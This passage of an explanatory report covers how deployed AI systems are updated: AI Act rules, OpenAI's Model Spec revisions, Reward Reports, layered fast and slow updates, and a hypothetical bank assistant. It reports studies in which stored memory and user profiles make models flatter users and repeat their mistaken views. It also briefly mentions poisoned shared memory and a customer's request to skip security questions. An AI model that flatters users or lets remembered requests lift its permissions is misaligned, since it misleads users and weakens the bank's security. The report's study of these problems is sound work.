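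The rules may also affect how operators test updates. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests "in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a separate regulated route for such tests. Schnurr points out that general-purpose models seem to have no equivalent, so it is unclear how the law treats an A/B test of a new chatbot model. If every such test counted as a release, operators might test less on real users and learn about faults later.

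The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with an old hiring program might therefore put off a useful redesign to keep the program exempt.

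These rules fit a general-purpose chatbot poorly because it usually has no conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare an update with. The chatbot can become a high-risk system if a company turns it into a recruiting tool, but Schnurr finds it less clear whether it does when personnel staff merely use it to summarise CVs. The developer still makes the decision for most updates to such a chatbot.

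Even a carefully chosen limit can become outdated, because the assessment of risks behind it may change. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts about models that estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from AI. These risk models are separate from the AI systems they assess, but they also need updates. The paper notes that some can revise their estimates as new test results and incident reports come in, and argues that progress will depend on institutions able to maintain risk models over time.

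### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

An operator can judge whether an update is merited only if it knows how the system should behave. OpenAI describes the intended behavior in its Model Spec, so a change to the document can change which later updates count as improvements. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of the document.

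Most revisions respond to events, which OpenAI lists as public criticism, problems that staff find during testing, changes to company policy, and new products or abilities. The company usually aims to describe behaviour that its models will reach within three months. It also wants the document to be easy to revise without becoming "an unstable moving target". Operators face the same conflict between lag and thrashing when they update a model.

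In the August 2026 revision, OpenAI removed guidance that was no longer needed because it was written for models that didn't reason before answering. Earlier versions had advised models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. The revision also clarified how models should respond to false premises and relate to teenagers, and added a section on being clear about their abilities and limits.

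When a model behaves differently from the Model Spec, OpenAI can change the model or the document. Sometimes the document is wrong, but a company could also rewrite a rule so that the model's behavior no longer counts as a fault. Because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, outsiders can see that the wording has changed, but they would also need to know the reason to judge whether the change was an improvement.

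Revisions also make progress harder to measure. OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, but it acknowledges that a small part of this comes from judging old models by newer rules. If a model follows 85 of 100 rules, and a revision replaces five of those 85 with five that it breaks, its score falls to 80 although its behaviour is the same. Scoring old and new models on both versions of the document would separate changes in behaviour from changes in the rules.

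### Asking the public

OpenAI also drew on outside feedback and research for a major revision of its Model Spec, which it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. At the time, it was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger attempt to turn such opinions into changes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, in their own language if they wished. The participants didn't read the Model Spec.

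To compare people's views with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If it is how often both ranked a pair of answers in the same order, chance alone would produce 50%. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

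OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether people's stated reasons supported them. In the other, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. However, the automated method might be able to handle the views of a million people, which is more than a researcher can read.

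The automated method also provided a small test of learning from single conversations versus batches. One version read one conversation at a time, which let it examine subtle problems in detail. Another read large batches, which could reveal wider patterns. Their proposals overlapped substantially, which suggests that the amount of feedback read at once mattered less than one might expect, at least when the result was a proposal for people to review rather than an immediate change to the model.

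OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. It published the results on August 27, 2025 and revised the Model Spec in September, so the last stage took about five weeks at most. During the review, staff considered risks that the participants hadn't judged, such as using chatbots for large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI was also less willing to change rules that users and developers can't override.

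A review like this makes sense because people who compare four answers to one question can't see what a rule would do across millions of conversations. But it also means that the public could only advise. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Doing so would have been an easy way to offer them an appeal, and might have shown whether they still held the same views after seeing the general rule.

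### Keeping a record with Reward Reports

The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, but not the reward it is trained to increase. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a separate document for this in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. A *Reward Report* records which kinds of feedback a system uses, which measures of success its designers considered, and why they chose the reward they did. It also states the conditions under which they will revise the report. Designers are meant to add to a Reward Report with each change, whereas other common documents, such as the "model cards" that accompany many AI models, mostly describe a finished model.

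Gilbert and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. But they argue that a company that repeatedly adjusts and redeploys an ordinary model is doing something similar, with engineers making some of the decisions. On this view, a chatbot would need a Reward Report even if people approved every update.

A Reward Report for Cursor's Composer would have recorded that the designers discarded examples with broken tool calls, and why. It could also have set a condition for review, such as a doubling in the share of broken calls. After the fix, the next entry would have explained why these calls now counted as failures, so that an engineer who joined a year later wouldn't start discarding them again to clean up the data.

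Gilbert and colleagues want these reports to be something outside auditors can check and people can use in court. They recommend making the reports part of the oversight of systems in safety-critical fields. AI companies publish much less about their rewards. Cursor keeps most of Composer's reward formula secret, and OpenAI explained the role of user ratings in the GPT-4o update only after withdrawing it.

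Companies have some reason for secrecy, because competitors could copy a published reward and users could exploit it. They could still give the full report to an auditor and publish a shorter version, which could leave out the exact weight of each signal. In the short version for the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have disclosed that thumbs-up ratings had become part of the reward and that it had no release test for flattery.

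## Can fast and slow updates be combined in one system?

Different parts of a configuration can be updated at different speeds. The usual proposal is that quick updates should change only what is local and easy to reverse, such as one user's stored preferences, while lasting or general changes should wait for more evidence. OpenAI did something like this in an emergency when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt overnight and then restored the older weights.

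Because reversing an update can't undo the harm it has already done, the operator also has to limit what quick updates can affect.

### Corrections now, training later

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system that combines fast and slow updates for professionals who want an AI assistant to work the way they do. When the professional corrects a draft, the system stores the rejected and corrected versions as a pair. It looks up these pairs when it handles later requests, so a correction can influence its output within hours. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the operator can fully reverse it. Once there are enough pairs and the pattern in them is statistically significant, the operator uses them to train the model. A quality check then blocks the new version if it is worse than the previous one.

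Weber and Taneja leave the question of how many corrections are enough to future work. This is a large gap, because the threshold determines how the system trades noise against lag. They are more specific about how much the assistant may do without approval. It gains independence in a skill only if the professional's correction rate for that skill has fallen and is now low, and a person explicitly agrees. It loses independence automatically if the rate rises too far. Because a low rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, they recommend planting test cases from time to time.

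An AI judge also creates pairs without the professional, by ranking several drafts of the same answer. In the pilot, each automatic pair had a weight of 0.35, compared with 1 for a human decision. If the system writes four drafts, the judge rejects three, and the three resulting pairs have a combined weight of 1.05. Training could then reflect the judge's rankings about as much as the professional's decisions.

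The evidence so far is thin. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and one collection of professional material, and an AI judge scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned the material into guidance on method and style. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to new topics, and returned to 0.957 when the system generated answers a different way. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, give no margins of error. The judge scored the answers before any human corrected them, and the paper reports no weight update, so the pilot doesn't measure what corrections achieve in either phase.

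### Why the layers need different speeds

Suppose that a two-week outage makes customers want answers 100 words longer than usual. A quick layer, such as the system prompt, adds the extra words at once. Meanwhile, training gradually moves this adjustment into the weights. Let $\theta_t$ be the length people want on day $t$, $w_t$ the length that the weights produce by default, and $m_t$ the quick layer's adjustment. If the quick layer always closes the gap, and training absorbs a fraction $\beta$ of the adjustment each day, then

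$$m_t = \theta_t - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \beta m_t.$$

After $n$ days, the weights have absorbed $100\,(1-(1-\beta)^n)$ of the 100 words. With $\beta = 0.3$, that is 99 words by the end of the outage. Once customers no longer want longer answers, the quick layer has to remove those 99 words from every answer. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weights absorb only 13 words in two weeks, but 97 if the wish for longer answers lasts a year. Customers get the right length throughout, because the quick layer supplies the rest.

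This is an example of *two-timescale learning*. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the slow part is almost constant while the fast part adjusts, and that the fast part settles before the slow part moves noticeably. *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (2022) restates a standard theorem that gives conditions under which both parts converge. The ratio of the slow step to the fast step must shrink to zero. The fast part must settle for any fixed value of the slow part, and the slow part must then settle too.

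The theorem doesn't give an operator a ratio to use. It also requires both step sizes to shrink over time, which suits a fixed target but not drifting preferences. *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) describes determining the relationship between the two rates as "subtle".

A quick fix can also leave too little feedback to train on. If the weights are trained only on complaints made after the fix, they may learn nothing, because customers have stopped complaining. The formula avoids this by training on the adjustment $m_t$ rather than the remaining error, which is zero. An operator should likewise keep a record of its quick fixes and train on those that prove lasting.

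*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines fast and slow updates in an agent that edits files and runs commands. When the agent fails at tasks, a language model writes short instructions, such as one to confirm before running a destructive command, which take effect immediately. The system trains the agent's weights later, when it has enough data and the user is asleep, is in a meeting or has been away from the keyboard for 30 minutes.

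The agent received the low reward for a failed task before the new instruction existed. Training on that reward would adjust the weights to correct a fault that the instruction has already fixed. The system therefore keeps such tasks out of the training data. It also discards all data collected under older instructions whenever the instructions change.

This keeps the weights from being trained on out-of-date behaviour, but it can also prevent training altogether. In a hypothetical system where training needs 200 tasks and the instructions change after every 50, training would never start. The published procedure also sends every failed task to the instruction writer and none to weight training. If an instruction doesn't fix a fault, the training data will contain little evidence that the fault remains.

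Xia and colleagues tested the system on 346 questions spread over 30 simulated working days. The model Kimi-K2.5 scored 21.4% without updates, 28.3% with the quick instructions alone, and 40.6% when training also updated its weights. The instructions alone did not increase the share of file tasks it completed without any error, which stayed at 2.0%, but adding weight training raised it to 16.5%. The researchers caution that gains of this size may not carry over to real use.

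In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between improving a set of prompts and training the model's weights. They hold the prompts fixed for several training steps at a time so that the weights aren't trained against constantly changing prompts. On a test of predicting what programs will output, accuracy was 42.8% when the method revised the prompts every 6 steps and 39.9% when it revised them every 48. But the more frequent schedule used 41.6% of its trial answers to revise prompts, compared with 6.0% for the less frequent one.

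They also tried an event trigger on a fact-checking task, revising the prompts only when training had stopped making progress. This saved work, but accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 22.9% for revising every 6 steps and 20.4% for the slowest schedule, every 48 steps.

The combination helped most when the task changed. In one run, the researchers switched to a new task every 200 steps. On the second task, training the weights alone gained 2.6 percentage points, while training the weights and prompts together gained 21.3. They suggest that the prompts store what is specific to each task, so the weights change less and can still learn something new. Automatic tests provided the rewards in these experiments, so the results don't show how the method would perform with mistaken or dishonest human ratings.

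### Memory as a per-observation update

Per-user memory is probably the most common fast layer. A chatbot can change it after a single remark, without waiting for anyone else's feedback. Keeping each user's memory separate also largely solves one problem with per-observation updates, because a user who feeds the chatbot falsehoods affects only their own conversations, whereas the attacker Hilel and colleagues describe could change everyone's answers.

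This protection disappears if users share a memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that harmful content spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among those with separate ones. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes that users share reusable experience but keep personal preferences separate. An operator should review anything that enters the shared part about as carefully as a change to the system prompt, since it can reach as many people.

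Memory can also make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this with user profiles. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested it with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's conversations or a short profile extracted from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

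With a profile, the share of answers that didn't suggest any fault rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. With the full conversations, it rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. If so, operators could reduce the problem by rewriting that instruction. Profiles made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so memory doesn't always have this effect.

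Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that memory can store a user's mistaken views, which the model may then repeat. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked models a related question. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, it switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 18% to 41% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to about 3 or 4%.

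The main cause seems to be that the systems store short extracts of what the user said and often drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated users admitted their mistake, one system's rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Accurate memories also corrected most of the moral answers that models had first got wrong. Memory therefore strengthens both true and false beliefs. Bensal and colleagues reduced the flattery by storing the assistant's replies too, or by summarising the conversation instead of extracting separate facts.

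Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher failure rates in *PersistBench*. The median across 18 models was 97.8% for flattery caused by memory and 53% for letting a memory about one subject affect an answer about another. But they searched for cases likely to cause failures, and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. If its answers were independent, a model that gave a bad answer half the time would fail about 88% of cases by this rule. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter these problems.

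Pulipaka and colleagues tried to fix this by letting the model see only memories worded similarly enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average flattery failures fell from 88% to 14%, and leakage between subjects fell from 50% to zero. However, the model then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. An operator would probably do better to restrict what enters the memory, which the researchers also recommend.

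### A bank's customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers questions about accounts, cards and loans. The bank and all its figures are invented. It could divide up the updates like this:

| Layer | Normal schedule | What triggers an extra change | Who decides | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | At once | A customer states a preference | The customer, within limits set by the bank | The customer deletes the entry |
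| System prompt | Weekly | Staff confirm a wrong answer, or a rule changes | The duty manager, with a lawyer for legal matters | Staff restore the old text; temporary lines expire |
| Weights | Every three months | None; staff respond to a serious fault by rolling back | A release board, after tests | Staff restore the old weights and the prompt lines that suit them |
| Written principles | Yearly | The law changes, or a case arises that the principles don't cover | A committee that includes customers | The committee restores the old text, and staff correct any model trained on the new one |

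Memory may contain only a customer's language, preferred style and accessibility needs, not permissions or opinions about investments. Tang and colleagues recommend keeping permissions in a separate record that only a verified decision by the user can change. If a customer writes "you can skip the security questions from now on", the assistant learns what the customer would like, but still has to ask the questions.

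**A burst of thumbs-down ratings.** The bank usually gets about 300 thumbs-down ratings a day. One morning it gets 2,000 in three hours. An automatic alarm alerts the duty manager but doesn't change the assistant. The manager reads a sample and finds that card payments are failing across the country, while the assistant keeps telling people to check their PIN. She adds a line about the outage to the system prompt and sets the line to expire at midnight. If the ratings had come from a few new accounts and she had found no real fault, she would have left the prompt alone.

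The memory leaves out requests like "never tell me to check my PIN again", because next month the customer may really have mistyped it. The training team also labels the morning's conversations as having taken place during an outage before using them. The 2,000 ratings are about 7% of the negative ratings in a quarter, but they may be most of the ones about declined cards. A model trained on them without the label might attribute every declined card to an outage.

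A new law gives customers 60 days instead of 30 to dispute a card payment, starting July 1. Ratings would be a poor trigger for this update, because a customer who hears the old deadline has no reason to complain until it costs them money. The bank knows the date in advance, so in June a lawyer approves a new line for the system prompt and staff test it. The line takes effect at midnight on July 1. The next training round teaches the model the new deadline, and staff remove the line only after the new model has passed the same tests without it.

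The committee doesn't need to revise the written principles if they already require the assistant to state customers' legal rights correctly. It would need to revise them if the law changed what the assistant is allowed to do, such as whether it can recommend loans.

**A slow shift in customers' wishes.** A growing number of customers want short answers. Anyone who asks for them gets them immediately, through the system's memory. The bank also surveys a panel of 1,000 customers every quarter, and the share who prefer short answers rises from 20% in January to 26% in April. The rise is larger than the margin of error, which is at most about 4 points, but most customers still prefer longer answers, so the default stays the same. The bank will change it at the next training round after two surveys in a row show a majority for short answers.

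The ratings might hardly change during this time, because customers who stored a preference no longer have a reason to complain. The bank therefore also counts how many customers have asked for shorter answers. This count shows the problem earlier than the ratings do, although it leaves out people who dislike long answers but never say so.

### How the layers can interfere with each other

When the bank makes short answers the default, a customer whose memory already contains "give shorter answers" may get answers that are too short, because the assistant has corrected the same fault twice. An entry that gives a target, such as "about 100 words", avoids this.

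Weights and prompts can also become dependent on each other. On the fact-checking task, Tiwari and colleagues' trained weights reached 17.9% accuracy with a prompt optimised for the original model, compared with 21.2% with the prompts they were trained with. A rollback that restores only the weights or only the prompt can therefore create an untested combination. But restoring the whole prompt from May may also bring back the old 30-day deadline. The bank should keep lines that state current facts separate from lines that compensate for the model's habits, and roll back only the second kind with the weights.

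Quick patches also accumulate. The instruction library that Xia and colleagues describe only grows. If the bank adds three lines a week to its system prompt and never removes any, after a year it will have 156 lines, and about 12,000 pairs of lines that might contradict each other. If each line expires after 90 days, it will have about 39 lines and 740 pairs. But an old fault can return when a line expires, so staff have to check whether the model still needs the line before they let it lapse.

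The hardest problem may be working out who is responsible for a bad answer. Suppose the assistant fails to mention a fee, and the customer is charged unexpectedly. A staff member had allowed the assistant's memory to record that the customer had a premium account, which was true until March. The system prompt includes an instruction not to list standard fees for premium customers. Each decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

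To trace such a fault, the bank can record which version of every layer produced each answer. Staff can then repeat the conversation with one layer changed at a time, much as Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt. Tracing faults this way may conflict with customers' control over their memory, since a customer who deletes an entry could also delete the evidence. The bank could keep a copy of deleted entries for a limited time and tell customers that it does.

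Weber and Taneja say that every update in their system can be traced to a specific human correction or decision. A stored correction is easy to trace, but training combines thousands of corrections, and a list of them doesn't show which one caused a particular answer. The bank should therefore put one person in charge of the assistant's answers as a whole, with the power to stop a change to any layer. Otherwise nobody may be responsible for a wrong answer, because the duty manager, the release board and the committee can each show that their own part worked as intended.
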